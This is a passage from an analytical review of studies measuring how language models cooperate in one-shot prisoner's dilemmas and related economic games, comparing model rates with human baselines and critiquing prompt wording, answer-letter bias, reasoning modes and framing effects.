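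In *Coopshift*, Liu, Du and colleagues (2026) found a decline that might be related. They had copies of the same model play each other for 200 rounds and varied how many past rounds the model could see. Showing forty rounds instead of two lowered cooperation by about 8 to 11 percentage points in models trained to follow instructions, but by only about 1 point in the versions without that training. However, those histories included the partners' defections, which could explain the drop, whereas GPT-3.5 could see only its own choices in the Japanese game.

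In newer models, the size of the payoffs can matter even when stake and position are not confounded. Han, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*, multiplied all the payoffs of a ten-round dilemma by factors from 0.01 to 1,000, keeping the same scale throughout each game. The five models, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok 4.20, changed their cooperation rates, often in opposite directions, so an average over the five would describe none of them well.

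### Which game counts as one-shot?

All three count as one-shot in the strict sense, because the partner is new each time and nobody learns the result. The students' 30 games were also one-shot by this standard.

The model responds to the rules alone only in the first game. By the third, the prompt also contains the two earlier games and the model's answers to them. GPT-3.5's cooperation rate fell by more than 50 percentage points between the first game and the third. To measure how a model treats a single stranger, a researcher would need to use only the first game or start a new conversation for each one.

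The human figure also has to change, because the students' 45% is an average over 30 games at three stake sizes, and the article doesn't report their first choices separately. A model in its first game has seen only one stake size, so people who played once are a better match. The Tokyo residents gave 32% of their money in a single game, although they were older than the students and could give part of the sum. Charness and colleagues found 34% cooperation in a one-shot game with the same K of 0.33, and Mengel's regression predicts 26%.

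GPT-3.5 cooperated 75–85% of the time in its first game, far more than any of these. Gemini's first-game rate must also have been far higher, since it averaged 61% overall and cooperated most in the first game.

GPT-4 sent the money 95 times in all, so even if all 95 had come in first games, its rate there would have been only about 25%. That is well below 34%, though barely below Mengel's 26%. The true rate is probably lower, because some of the 95 likely came in later games. The same calculation gives DeepSeek-R1 an upper limit of 17%. Whether GPT-3.5 looks more or less cooperative than people therefore depends on the choice of position, but GPT-4 and DeepSeek-R1 don't look generous whichever position is used.

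### A second wording and a lower temperature

Polachek and colleagues kept the role, payoffs and answer letters the same in their second wording. The first wording is about sending or keeping an endowment, while the second refers to "this game" and calls the options Strategy A and Strategy B.

| Second wording | 100 yen | 200 yen | 400 yen |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-3.5 Turbo | 49.2% | 58.3% | 46.7% |
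| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 55.8% | 57.5% | 59.9% |
| ChatGPT-4.0 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The 58.3% for GPT-3.5 at 200 yen is a correction, calculated from the 217 cooperative answers out of 372 listed in the table of Polachek and colleagues' 2024 discussion paper. The table prints 79.8%, which would be right for 217 out of 272, so either the percentage or the count is wrong. If the percentage is right, the new wording raised GPT-3.5's cooperation rate by 20 points at that stake.

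Even without that figure, GPT-3.5 was sensitive to the wording. At 400 yen, its rate fell by 17 points, far more than chance would explain. Gemini's rates fell by 1 to 5 points.

Polachek and colleagues describe the effect of the new wording on GPT-4 and DeepSeek-R1 as a slight decrease. The drop was small in percentage points, but it eliminated what little cooperation there was. GPT-4 sent the money in 95 of 1,157 valid answers under the first wording and in none of 1,189 under the second.

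In both versions, A always meant cooperation and came first. A preference for the letter A could therefore partly explain GPT-3.5's high cooperation rate in the first game, and a preference for B could partly explain GPT-4's defection. *The Machine Psychology of Cooperation* (2023), an earlier study of GPT models, swapped the labels and reversed the order of the options in its prompts, which makes it possible to measure such preferences.

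Polachek and colleagues report the results of their check at a temperature of zero in a chart, but this run is no substitute for the main one. If GPT-3.5 has the position rates worked out above, it would answer A, A, B in almost every query at temperature zero. That alone would produce cooperation rates of 50% at 100 yen and 75% at both 200 and 400 yen, even if the stakes had no effect on its answers. GPT-4's 8% would fall to almost zero.

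### Why does GPT-4 keep the money here?

GPT-4 cooperated in 92% of first rounds when given MobLab's instructions. In the sequential game that Bauer and colleagues used, it cooperated 93% of the time after its partner had cooperated. Nobody has compared these prompts on the same version of GPT-4, so any explanation for the 8% is partly guesswork.

The payoffs probably don't explain why GPT-4 defected here. K was 0.14 in the MobLab game and 0.33 in the Japanese game, so cooperation should have been more attractive in the Japanese game. An instruction to be selfish can't be the reason either. Lorè and Heydari told their models to seek the highest possible score, but the prompt here contains no such instruction.

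The number of rounds may explain part of the difference from MobLab's five-round game. It can't explain the difference from Bauer and colleagues' results, because their second movers had no later rounds to play. Fear of a selfish partner doesn't fit both experiments either. In Bauer and colleagues' experiment, GPT-4 cooperated in 68.5% of cases when it knew that its partner had already defected, so merely suspecting a defection should not have lowered its rate to 8% in the Japanese experiment.

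The role is a more plausible cause. MobLab's chatbots answered as helpful assistants, whereas here GPT-4 had to answer as a student. It may have predicted that a student would keep the money. Because the model mostly gives the likelier answer, even a moderate lean toward keeping the money could produce a very low cooperation rate. However, Bauer and colleagues found that GPT-4 predicts far more cooperation than people actually show.

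GPT-4 may also have recognised the game and given the textbook answer. The Japanese prompt mentions an endowment, a stranger and simultaneous decisions, much as a textbook would, and it spells out every outcome. The second wording adds "game" and "strategy", and with it cooperation disappeared. This fits that explanation, although the two prompts also differ in other ways.

*Impact of Task Phrasing on Presumptions in Large Language Models* (2026) gives some evidence that recognizing a game affects how a model plays it. GPT-4o identified an iterated prisoner's dilemma from a description that didn't name the game. When the researchers flipped the payoff matrix, its reasoning still contained some of the familiar payoffs. First-round defection rose from 0 to 70% when it answered directly, but only to 35% when it wrote out its reasoning first. A model that associates the repeated game with cooperation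 could just as well associate the one-shot game with defection.

Different versions of GPT-4 might also behave differently. Mei and colleagues used the 14 March 2023 release, while Polachek and colleagues identify theirs only as ChatGPT-4.0.

General selfishness is a better explanation for DeepSeek-R1 than for GPT-4. Polachek, Romano and Tonguc tested both models again in *Strategic Reasoning and Sensitivity to Stakes in the Dictator and Ultimatum Games* (2026), having them divide sums from 20 to 200,000 rupees. When the partner could not refuse, DeepSeek-R1 almost always gave nothing. When the partner could refuse, its most common offer was one rupee, and its written reasoning covered how little it could offer without being refused. *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (2025) likewise found that reasoning models cooperate less. GPT-4 offered about as much as people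 did when the partner could refuse and gave even more when the partner could not, which a model indifferent to its partner's payoff would not have done.

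## Llama, Mistral and Qwen in a copy of a Barcelona field experiment

Polachek and colleagues let their models answer only with the letter A or B. Cera Palatsi and colleagues found that this restriction can make a small model's choices look almost random. When they let Meta's Llama reason at length and discarded the answers with faulty reasoning, its choices became much more like those of people who had played the same games.

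### Visitors to a games festival

Those people took part in the study reported in *Humans display a reduced set of consistent behavioral phenotypes in dyadic games* (Poncela-Casasnovas, Gutiérrez-Roig and colleagues, 2016). The researchers recruited 541 visitors, aged 31 on average, at a games festival in Barcelona in December 2014. Each visitor played 13 to 18 games on a tablet, with a new anonymous partner and new payoffs every time. Randomly chosen colours stood for the two options.

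R was always 10 points and P always 5, while T ranged from 5 to 15 and S from 0 to 10, which gives 11 × 11 = 121 games. Every 40 points earned a ticket in a lottery for four shopping coupons worth 50 euros each. If one lottery covered all the visitors, each visitor won about 37 cents on average.

The human players changed partners after each game, so each game was one-shot, but they saw the result of one game before starting the next. In the prisoner's dilemmas, their cooperation declined slightly over the rounds. The human rates therefore come from people with a little practice, whereas the models had no memory of earlier games.

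### Only 25 of the 121 games are dilemmas

A game on this grid is a prisoner's dilemma only if T is above 10 and S is below 5. Five values of each qualify, which makes 25 games. In many of the other games, defection isn't the dominant strategy, and in some of them cooperation is. Poncela-Casasnovas and colleagues found that people cooperated 29% of the time (±2 points) in the 25 dilemmas and 49% over the whole grid.

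A rate of 29% is low for these payoffs. The dilemma in the middle of the group has a T of 13 and an S of 2, so K is 0.45. Interpolating between Charness and colleagues' rates gives 46% for this K, and Mengel's regression gives 36%. Practice may explain part of the difference, since Dal Bó's students also cooperated less after seeing some results.

About half of the visitors defected in nearly all of their dilemmas, of which each faced only about three. Poncela-Casasnovas and colleagues used a clustering algorithm to sort people by their behaviour across the different kinds of game, and described each group with a simple rule:

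- 20% cooperated only if R was above T.
- 21% cooperated only if S was above P.
- 30% cooperated only if S was at least as high as T.
- 17% almost always cooperated.
- 12% chose more or less at random.

The rules of the three largest groups lead to defection in a prisoner's dilemma. If everybody had followed their rule exactly, the cooperation rate would have been 17% plus half of 12%, or 23%. The actual rate was 29%, so some people whose rule was to defect occasionally cooperated.

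Cera Palatsi and colleagues report the models' average cooperation rates only across all 121 games. These averages are a poor guide to the dilemmas, because a player who always followed the Nash equilibrium would never cooperate in a dilemma yet would average 50% over the grid, slightly more than people did. The researchers show the rates for individual games only as colours in a chart, but their other results narrow down the rates in the dilemmas.

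| | All 121 games | The 25 dilemmas |
|---|---|---|
| People | 48% | 29% |
| Llama | 40% | probably below 40% |
| Qwen | 57% | at most about 42% |
| Mistral | 72% | probably about 39% or more |

The 48% for people is the figure that Cera Palatsi and colleagues use, a point below the one in the original article. The estimates for the models in the last column rest on the following reasoning:

- Llama cooperated less where T was above R, as it is in every dilemma, so its rate there was probably below its overall average.
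- Qwen played close to the Nash equilibrium, with an average squared difference of 0.036 per game. Even if the whole difference came from the 25 dilemmas, Qwen's rate in them could be no higher than √(0.036 × 121 / 25) = 0.42.
- Mistral also cooperated less where T was above R, which is the case in 55 games. If it had cooperated every time in the other 66, it would still have needed a rate of (0.722 × 121 − 66) / 55 = 0.39 in those 55 to reach its average. Its choices depended mainly on T, so its rate in the dilemmas was probably similar or higher.

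Mistral therefore probably cooperated more than people in the dilemmas. Llama and Qwen could have cooperated more or less than people, though Qwen's rate can't have been more than about 13 points above the human rate. In Gao and Raffo's experiment, by contrast, a Qwen model cooperated in every round with changing partners. The prompts differed, so a model's brand alone doesn't help much to predict cooperation.

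Cera Palatsi and colleagues claim that Llama reproduces human behaviour largely because its cooperation rates correlate at 0.89 with people's across the 121 games. But the Nash equilibrium correlates at 0.78 with the human rates, although it predicts no cooperation in the dilemmas, where people do cooperate. Much of any correlation here comes from the difference between dilemmas and games in which cooperating is in a player's own interest, and a model can reproduce this difference without cooperating at the human rate in either kind of game.

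### From a bare letter to a filtered argument

The three models were small enough to run on a researcher's own hardware: Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, and versions of Mistral and Qwen2.5 with 7 billion each. They answered as helpful assistants, without pretending to be people, and played each game 20 times. Cera Palatsi and colleagues randomly varied whether A or B meant cooperation. They obtained the choices in four ways:

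| Method | Procedure | Llama's choices |
|---|---|---|
| Bare letter | Llama gives only A or B | Almost random |
| Long answer | Llama explains its choice, and Qwen reads the explanation and reports the letter | More cooperation where cooperation is the dominant strategy |
| Guided reasoning | The prompt adds steps for comparing the outcomes | Clearly more cooperation where S is at least T, and less where T is above R |
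| Guided reasoning with a filter | Qwen also rejects explanations that contain errors | Closest to the human pattern |

When Llama answered with only a letter, it cooperated about 50% of the time in the dilemmas, some 20 points more than people, which could look like generosity. Most of that apparent generosity disappears with guided reasoning. Random choice could also explain some of the high cooperation rates in other studies of small models, but it can't explain why Claude 3.5 Sonnet always pushed in the MobLab game or why GPT-4 almost always kept its yen.

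Qwen's choices showed some pattern when it answered with only a letter and a clear one when it gave long answers, whereas Mistral's showed none until the researchers added the guided steps. Comparing the three models on letter-only answers would therefore have partly measured how well each one performs without written reasoning.

In the guided steps, the model has to group the four outcomes by its own choice and compare the outcomes within each group. If T is 15, R is 10, P is 5 and S is 1, cooperating earns 10 or 1 points and defecting earns 15 or 5. Defecting has the better best case and the better worst case, as it does in every prisoner's dilemma, because T is above R and P is above S. A model that follows the steps correctly and considers only its own points will therefore defect. The dominance argument leads to the same answer through a slightly different comparison, of 15 with 10 and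 5 with 1.

Asking for reasoning can thus change the choice as well as make it clearer. In *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, step-by-step reasoning also made GPT-4o cooperate much less in a related four-player game. *Exploit or conform?* (Klingborg, Cimpeanu and Stewart, 2026) reports that newer open models that reason before answering rarely cooperate in a one-shot dilemma either. The three models it tested cooperated consistently under only one version of the prompt, which said that the user cared about conforming to the community's beliefs but didn't ask for a belief to express. However, the payoffs in that study, with a K of 0.17, favoured cooperation much less than those in most of the Barcelona dilemmas.

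Having one model read another's answers introduces some error, but probably not much. Cera Palatsi and colleagues checked 100 long answers by hand and found that Qwen identified the choice correctly in 97% of them, compared with 83% for Mistral. They therefore used Qwen to read all three models' answers.

They also used Qwen as the filter. It labelled each explanation good or bad, depending on whether the arithmetic was right, the outcomes were described correctly and the final choice followed from the reasoning. After a bad explanation, the model had to play the game again. Some games produced so many rejections that the program would never have finished, so the researchers temporarily switched the filter off for them. At most a quarter of the answers in any game were accepted without the filter.

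With the filter, the average squared difference between Llama's rates and people's was 0.031 per game. A model with exactly the human rates would still score about 0.014 by chance, because each game had only 20 answers from the model and about 69 choices from people. A model that flipped a coin each time would score at least 0.05, given how people's rates differed between the kinds of game. Llama is roughly halfway between the two, so it does resemble people, but less closely than the correlation of 0.89 suggests.

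### Does the filter produce the match?

Cera Palatsi and colleagues tried several versions of the guided steps and of the filter. They kept the ones that produced the most cooperation in games where S was at least as high as T, because they considered cooperation the only sensible choice there. Cooperation is the dominant strategy in nearly all of those games, but it is also dominant in six games where S is below T, for example when S is 6 and T is 9, so a player who cares only about her own points has no reason to treat S = T as a cutoff.

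The people in Barcelona cooperated far more when S was at least T, apparently because many of them didn't want to end up with less than their partner. The researchers tuned their method on one side of the line S = T, which matters in the human data but not in the theory. They then found that Llama and people both change their behaviour at that line, one of the main similarities between the two. The tuning may have helped to create this similarity, even though nobody adjusted the method to fit the human rates directly.

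They did not tune on the dilemmas, but the filter could still have changed the cooperation rate in them. Its instructions include six labelled sample explanations, and the only one about a prisoner's dilemma explains a defection and is labelled good. Qwen, whose own play was closest to the Nash equilibrium, might therefore have been more likely to reject explanations that ended in cooperation.

Suppose Llama cooperates with probability c before filtering, and the filter accepts a share a of its cooperative answers and a share d of its defections. Because the model replays a game after each rejection, the measured rate becomes

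ca / (ca + (1 − c)d)

If Llama chose at random (c = 0.5) and the filter accepted 40% of cooperative answers and 80% of defections, the measured cooperation rate would be 0.20 / (0.20 + 0.40) = 33%. Random choices would therefore produce a rate close to the human 29%. These acceptance rates are invented, but the researchers could easily check the real ones by counting how often the filter rejected each choice.

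Cera Palatsi and colleagues compare the filter to an attention check, which catches human subjects who answer carelessly. Such checks are common, and Gächter and colleagues used one. But Poncela-Casasnovas and colleagues gave their visitors a tutorial and answered questions without testing whether they had understood. Their 29% therefore includes the choices of people who misread the table or picked a colour at random, while the filter removes most of a model's mistakes.

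The instructions differed as well. Cera Palatsi and colleagues repeatedly read the models' answers and reworded the prompt to correct what they saw as misconceptions. Some answers had recommended cooperating to influence later rounds, so they stressed in the final prompt that the game is played only once. Others had recommended defecting to beat the other player, so they explained that the difference in points doesn't matter. Both corrections are reasonable, but the festival visitors weren't told that point differences don't matter, and nearly a third of them behaved as if they were competing. The researchers also promised 10 euros per point in the prompt, far more than a visitor could expect from the lottery.

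Decisions like these can change the results substantially. *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models* (2025) re-examined a well-known study that used a model in place of human respondents. The correlation between the model's results and the human ones ranged from 0.23 to 0.84, depending on the configuration. Someone who tried many configurations and reported only the best would greatly overstate how well the model imitates people.

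The strongest point in Cera Palatsi and colleagues' favour is that all three models went through the same final procedure but behaved differently. Qwen stayed close to the Nash equilibrium, and Mistral resembled neither the equilibrium nor people. If the filter simply produced human-like choices, Qwen and Mistral should have made them too. The researchers use the differences mainly to argue that the models weren't just reproducing the published experiment, since all three had probably been trained on similar text. This is less convincing, because one model might have memorised a study that another hadn't.

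### Games that nobody has played yet

New human data would settle the matter better than further analysis of the old data. Cera Palatsi and colleagues had Llama play an extended grid of 441 games, in which S and T both run from 0 to 20. The Barcelona experiment did not include 320 of these games. The researchers then preregistered the design for a future experiment with people, publishing it in advance so that nobody can adjust it to suit the results. Llama can't have memorised human choices that don't exist yet, so if its predictions turn out to be right, tuning on the old data will be a much weaker explanation for their accuracy.

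Twenty-five of the new games are prisoner's dilemmas, with T from 16 to 20 and S from 0 to 4. Cera Palatsi and colleagues plan to compare Llama's predictions with the Nash equilibrium, which is easy to outperform in these games because it predicts no cooperation.

The Barcelona data provide two stronger baselines for Llama's predictions. The rules for the five groups of visitors predict 23% cooperation in each of the new dilemmas. Poncela-Casasnovas and colleagues also found that average cooperation over the grid depended almost entirely on T − S. With R and P fixed, K equals 5 / (T − S), so K described average cooperation well. A researcher could extend the curve of cooperation against K to the new payoffs in a few minutes, without a language model. Unless Llama predicts the new cooperation rates better than this curve does, there is little reason to use it as a stand-in for people in these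 games.

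## Models that reason before answering: Li and Shirado

When Cera Palatsi and colleagues made Llama compare the outcomes step by step, the comparison favoured defection in every prisoner's dilemma. Yuxuan Li and Hirokazu Shirado of Carnegie Mellon University asked whether reasoning lowers cooperation more generally. In *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, they compared five standard models with counterparts that reason before answering. They gave each model the same one-shot prisoner's dilemma 100 times.

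| | Standard version | Reasoning version |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: GPT-4o and o1 | 95% | 16% |
| Google: Gemini 2.0 Flash and Flash Thinking | 96% | 3% |
| Alibaba: Qwen3-30B, thinking off and on | 100% | 0% |
| Anthropic: Claude 3.7 Sonnet, thinking off and on | 100% | 96% |
| DeepSeek: V3 and R1 | 3% | 0% |

The reasoning version cooperated less in all five pairs, but the drop was large in only three. DeepSeek-V3 rarely cooperated even without reasoning, and Claude cooperated almost every time in both modes. Li and Shirado report Claude's four-point drop as statistically significant, but an exact test, which suits such small counts better, gives p = 0.12.

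They found much the same in a public goods game. Four players start with 100 points each and either keep them or contribute them all to a pool, which the experimenter doubles and divides equally. A contributor gets back only 50 of her points, so keeping them leaves her 50 points better off whatever the others do. Yet each player ends with 200 points if everyone contributes and 100 if nobody does. GPT-4o contributed 96% of the time and o1 20%. With thinking turned on, the rate fell from 100% to 2% for Gemini, from 64% to 0% for Qwen, from 23% to 0% for DeepSeek and from 99% to 93% for Claude. Over both games, Claude defected once in 200 answers without thinking and 11 times with it, so thinking probably has a small effect on Claude.

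### The prompt and the missing human baseline

Li and Shirado's prisoner's dilemma has the same payoffs as Aya and Ken's game, in points instead of yen, so K is 0.33. The prompt describes the two options but gives the model no role or goal. It also leaves the number of rounds open, describing "future interaction" as uncertain. Li and Shirado did this to avoid end-of-game effects, the tendency to defect when nobody can retaliate later. But a one-shot game is meant to measure what players do in that situation. Some of GPT-4o's cooperation might therefore be an attempt to secure cooperation in later rounds. The open ending can't by itself explain the gap between the two versions of a model, because both received the same prompt.

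Li and Shirado tested no people. They adapted their games from an earlier human study but changed the rules, so its results are not a matched baseline either. With these payoffs, people would cooperate 34% of the time judging by the rates that Charness and colleagues found, or 26% judging by Mengel's regression. The students in Hokkaido gave about 60% of the time when the stake was 100 yen. Both versions of Claude and the standard versions of GPT-4o, Gemini and Qwen cooperated far more than any of these baselines. Both DeepSeek models and the reasoning versions from the other three companies cooperated less than all of them, although o1 comes close to the lowest, with a 95% interval of 10% to 24%. So for three of the five companies, whether the model cooperates more than people depends on which version the researcher picks.

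### Changing the reasoning but not the model

OpenAI released o1 about seven months after GPT-4o and may have changed much else, such as the training data or the safety training. Li and Shirado assume that the paired models share the same foundations, but any of these changes could have lowered cooperation. Making one model reason more or less avoids this problem, because its learned parameters stay the same and so can't cause a difference in its choices.

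Li and Shirado had GPT-4o reason before answering in the public goods game, in two ways. In the first, they had it write a set number of reasoning steps before its conclusion, and repeated the prompt whenever it wrote too many or too few. Contributions fell from 96% to under 40% with five or six steps, and only a little further, to 33%, with fifteen. In one five-step answer, GPT-4o clarified the objective, worked out the consequences of contributing and of not contributing, and compared them. It finished by allowing for uncertainty and maximising its own interest, though the prompt had not asked it to maximise anything.

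In the second, they let GPT-4o answer and then added the instruction "Reflect on your previous response. Consider the outcomes and respond again." Contributions fell to about 40%. This is weaker evidence, because a model may take a request to reconsider as a hint that its first answer was wrong. Suppose GPT-4o switched with probability s, whichever answer it had given first. Starting from 96%, the new rate would be

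0.96(1 − s) + 0.04s

which is 41% when s is 0.6. Indiscriminate switching would therefore produce the same result as a change of mind about the game. Giving the instruction to a model that starts out defecting, such as o1, would separate the two explanations. If o1 then contributed much more often, reflection would not be making models selfish.

The step-by-step version doesn't have this weakness, because the model gives no first answer that it could then abandon. But it required a structured reply format that the ordinary answers didn't use, so a fairer control would have used the same format with a single step.

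The best evidence on the prisoner's dilemma comes from Claude and Qwen, because Li and Shirado could turn thinking on and off in each while using what they treat as the same model. With thinking on, Claude's cooperation rate fell by 4 percentage points, while Qwen's fell from 100% to 0%. The effects probably differ because the two companies trained their models differently, but the experiment can't identify which part of the training matters.

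### Generosity or a preference for Option A?

Cooperation was always Option A and always came first. Li and Shirado recommend randomising the order in future work. Their own punishment games allow a rough check, because Option A there means paying 6 points to take 30 points away from a player who has behaved selfishly. These are the shares of answers in which the standard models chose Option A:

| | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods | Punishing a partner who gave nothing | Punishing someone who took from a third player |
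|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 95% | 96% | 13% | 98% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 96% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 100% | 99% | 92% | 97% |
| Qwen3-30B | 100% | 64% | 96% | 100% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3% | 23% | 90% | 95% |

GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 clearly didn't just pick option A whatever it meant. Gemini chose A in 396 of 400 answers, so it may be both generous and strict, or it may favour the first option. If reasoning only removed a bias toward the first option, the model would seem to have become less generous.

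In the dictator game, the model answers with an amount from 0 to 100 points instead of a letter, so a preference for the letter A can't affect the result. All five models gave less when they reasoned. The average gift fell from 50 points to 42 for OpenAI's pair, from 47 to 30 for Gemini, from 49 to 28 for DeepSeek, from 41 to 32 for Claude and from 50 to 10 for Qwen. Reasoning therefore reduces giving, even if a preference for A exaggerates the drop in the other games. Three of the reasoning versions gave close to the human average of about 30% that Torres-Carballo and colleagues used. The same three cooperated 3%, 0% and 96% of the time in the prisoner's dilemma, so a human-like result in one game is weak evidence of a human-like result in the other.

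### Do people become more selfish when they think?

Li and Shirado took their title from a 2012 paper by David Rand, Joshua Greene and Martin Nowak, who found that people who decided faster in a public goods game cooperated more. Verkoeijen and Bouwmeester (2014), in *Does Intuition Cause Cooperation?*, summarise the hypothesis that people come to cooperate by intuition because it usually benefits them in daily life, and act selfishly only after reflection. Faster deciders might differ from slower ones in other ways, so researchers test the idea by hurrying some subjects and making others wait.

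The results of these tests conflict. According to *Is intuition really cooperative?*, a meta-analysis by Rand included 27 studies of time limits or delays. Independent groups ran 12 of them, and none of those found that time pressure increased cooperation. The article then reports evidence that it does, which its researchers believe is the first from an independent group. In *The role of trust in the social heuristics hypothesis*, by contrast, time pressure had no significant effect. *Time Pressure Increases Cooperation in Competitively Framed Social Dilemmas*, a large replication of an experiment by Rand, Newman and Wurzbacher, supports the hypothesis for games presented as a competition.

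Capraro and Cococcioni (2016), in *Rethinking spontaneous giving*, even found the opposite, that time pressure reduced cooperation in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma. Earlier experimenters had started the timer after the instructions, so subjects could think for as long as they liked first. Capraro and Cococcioni put the instructions and the choice on the same timed screen.

Some of the hurried subjects miss the deadline, which makes these experiments harder to interpret. The 2012 team excluded these subjects from some analyses. If slow deciders are also less cooperative, excluding them from the hurried group alone makes time pressure seem to increase cooperation. Researchers working with a language model don't have this problem, because they control whether it writes out its reasoning. Li and Shirado present this control as an advantage of their method.

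Li and Shirado also conclude that the models mirror the human pattern, but the two are similar at most in the direction of the effect. The effect was 0.40 standard deviations in one of the 2012 experiments, while the difference between GPT-4o and o1 in the prisoner's dilemma is about 1.9 on a comparable scale for proportions. If thinking does make people more selfish, the effect is far smaller than in these models.

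### Why reasoning might lower cooperation

In an earlier version of the paper, Li and Shirado suggest that the models' initial generosity may come from training on human feedback that favours considerate answers. They trace the reasoning techniques partly to poker programs. In poker one player's gain is another's loss, so models that use these techniques might treat the dilemma as a contest.

The punishment games count against the second half of this explanation. A competitive player should be willing to give up 6 points to take 30 from her partner, since that puts her 24 points further ahead. But all five reasoning versions punished a selfish partner less often than their standard counterparts did. For Qwen, the rate fell from 96% to 57%. Plain self-interest fits better, because a self-interested player would avoid punishing, which loses points for no certain return, and would defect in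 the dilemma, which always earns more than cooperating.

If reasoning helps a model find the choice that earns the most points, it should increase cooperation in games where cooperating earns the most. De Melo, Feng and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* with a "harmony game", in which cooperating earns more points whatever the other player does. Claude 3.5, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o cooperated about 60% of the time, while the newer reasoning models Claude 4.6, Gemini 3 and GPT-5.2 always cooperated. Some of the older models' defections were apparently mistakes. For example, GPT-4o once justified defecting as the safer choice against a competitive partner, although defecting could only lose it points.

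This comparison is again between different products, and de Melo and colleagues call for an experiment that turns thinking on and off in one model. When they reduced thinking, the newer models still did better than the older ones in the harmony game, so some of the improvement may come from training.

### Newer models

By 2026, turning reasoning off no longer reliably restored cooperation. In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used a one-shot prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, so K was again 0.33. Gemini 3 Flash nearly always defected, with or without reasoning. Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and a newer Qwen model without built-in reasoning did the same. Only GPT-4o still cooperated about half the time.

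The payoffs in their results are consistent with this. Each cooperative choice takes one point from the chooser and gives the partner two, so the average payoff is 1 plus the cooperation rate. The six entrants, counting the two Gemini settings separately, averaged 1.097 points, which implies a cooperation rate of 9.7%. GPT-4o alone would contribute 8.3 percentage points of that by cooperating half the time, so the other five would average under 2%.

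However, Tewolde and colleagues told every model to maximise its own points. A model that follows this instruction should defect, even if it would otherwise cooperate. Li and Shirado set no such goal, and GPT-4o cooperated 95% of the time in their version of the game. The newer models may therefore be less generous than GPT-4o, or just better at following the instruction. Tewolde and colleagues suspect that developers now train even standard models on text written by reasoning models. If so, a model could behave like a reasoning model even with its reasoning switched off.

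Affonso also found that turning on reasoning made little difference, this time at higher cooperation rates. Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated 28.5% of the time in its standard version and 26.5% in its thinking version, and the two versions of Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 39.3% and 39.8% of the time. However, these rates come mostly from ten-round games. The standard versions also wrote some text while deciding, which may have had some of the same effect as reasoning.

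Reasoning models also contributed less than standard ones in a repeated public goods game in which players could join a group that allowed punishments and rewards. Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, report average contributions of 5 to 13 tokens out of 20 for reasoning models and 14 to 19 for standard ones, compared with 18.3 for people in the experiment they adapted. But the average for OpenAI's o3-mini rose from 9.3 tokens at its low reasoning setting to 12.6 at its high one, whereas GPT-4o cooperated less when it reasoned in the single-shot game.

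More reasoning could plausibly have opposite effects on cooperation in one-shot and repeated games, because generosity can be rewarded when the players meet again. In de Melo and colleagues' 20-round dilemma, the newer reasoning models cooperated with generous partners 91% of the time, compared with 74% for the older models. Self-interest could explain most of this, but not why Claude 4.6 still cooperated with these partners in the last round. GPT-5.2 always defected in that round.

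## The same payoffs in different words: two studies of framing

Reasoning changed how often some models cooperated, and rewording the game without changing its payoffs can have an even larger effect. In the yen experiment, GPT-4 cooperated rarely under the first wording and never under the second. When Lorè and Heydari (2024) changed the whole story around the payoffs in *Strategic behavior of large language models and the role of game structure*, GPT-4 went from never cooperating to cooperating almost every time.

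### Five scenes for one dilemma

Lorè and Heydari tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2. In each run, they placed the model in one of five scenes and told it that it would choose only once, without first talking to the other player. The model had to answer C to cooperate or D to defect. T, R, P and S were always 10, 5, 3 and 2 points, which gives a K of 0.25. They ran each scene 300 times.

Lorè and Heydari's article shows the cooperation rates only in charts. *Same Game, Different Story* (Mousavi Davoudi, Gharagozlou and colleagues, 2026) estimates the rates for the business and friendship scenes from the charts, so the percentages below are approximate. For the other three scenes, Lorè and Heydari's descriptions give only a rough order.

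| Scene | What the points stand for | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Llama 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two chief executives | The firm's profit | 9% | 0% | 3% |
| Two friends | Benefit to the friendship, fit with personal values | 32% | 99% | 91% |
| Two industry leaders choosing an environmental policy | The company's interests and public image | Low | Low, but above business | Second highest |
| Two teammates | Chances of promotion | Fairly low | Low | Low |
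| Two national delegates | Economic or geopolitical gains | Among the higher rates | Low | Low |

Judging by the rates that Charness and colleagues found, people would cooperate about 29% of the time with these payoffs. Mengel's regression predicts 40%. All three models cooperated at rates below both estimates in the business scene, but GPT-4 and Llama 2 cooperated at rates far above both in the friendship scene.

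GPT-3.5 cooperated 9% of the time in the business scene, far below the 65% that Brookins and DeBacker found, but self-interest is a poor explanation. Lorè and Heydari also used a harmony game, where cooperating always earns more, and GPT-3.5 cooperated only 19% of the time there as a chief executive. When they asked for its reasons, it described 2 points as more than 3. It may also have favoured the letter D. In the business scene, GPT-4 cooperated every time in the harmony game and never in the prisoner's dilemma, so its choices did follow the payoffs.

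Lorè and Heydari conclude from an average over four games that the game matters more than the scene for GPT-4, and that the reverse is true for GPT-3.5. In the prisoner's dilemma alone, however, switching the scene from business to friendship changed GPT-4's cooperation rate by 99 percentage points and GPT-3.5's by 24.

The scenes also set different goals. A chief executive wants profit, but a friend wants whatever is best for the friendship, and the prompt mentions "the most harmonious outcome". Taken literally, the 10 points for defecting already include any damage to the friendship. But it's hard to imagine a friendship that benefits most when one friend lets the other down, so a model could reasonably give that number less weight. GPT-4 may therefore have cooperated because it was given a different goal, not just because the same goal was described differently.

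### A single choice as a reason to cooperate

When Lorè and Heydari asked GPT-4 to explain its choice in the friendship scene, its output gave the lack of later rounds as a reason to cooperate. The explanation described a one-time choice as a significant sign of the trust between two friends. It also called choosing what benefits both prudent, since there would be "no opportunity for iterative learning or adjustment". Lorè and Heydari take this to mean that a friend who defects gets no later chance to make up for it.

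The argument makes sense if the friendship continues after the game. In the prompt, the friends have a discussion in which each learns what the other chose, so a defector would have to face a friend who knows they defected. The choice then has consequences outside the game, so the dilemma isn't fully one-shot.

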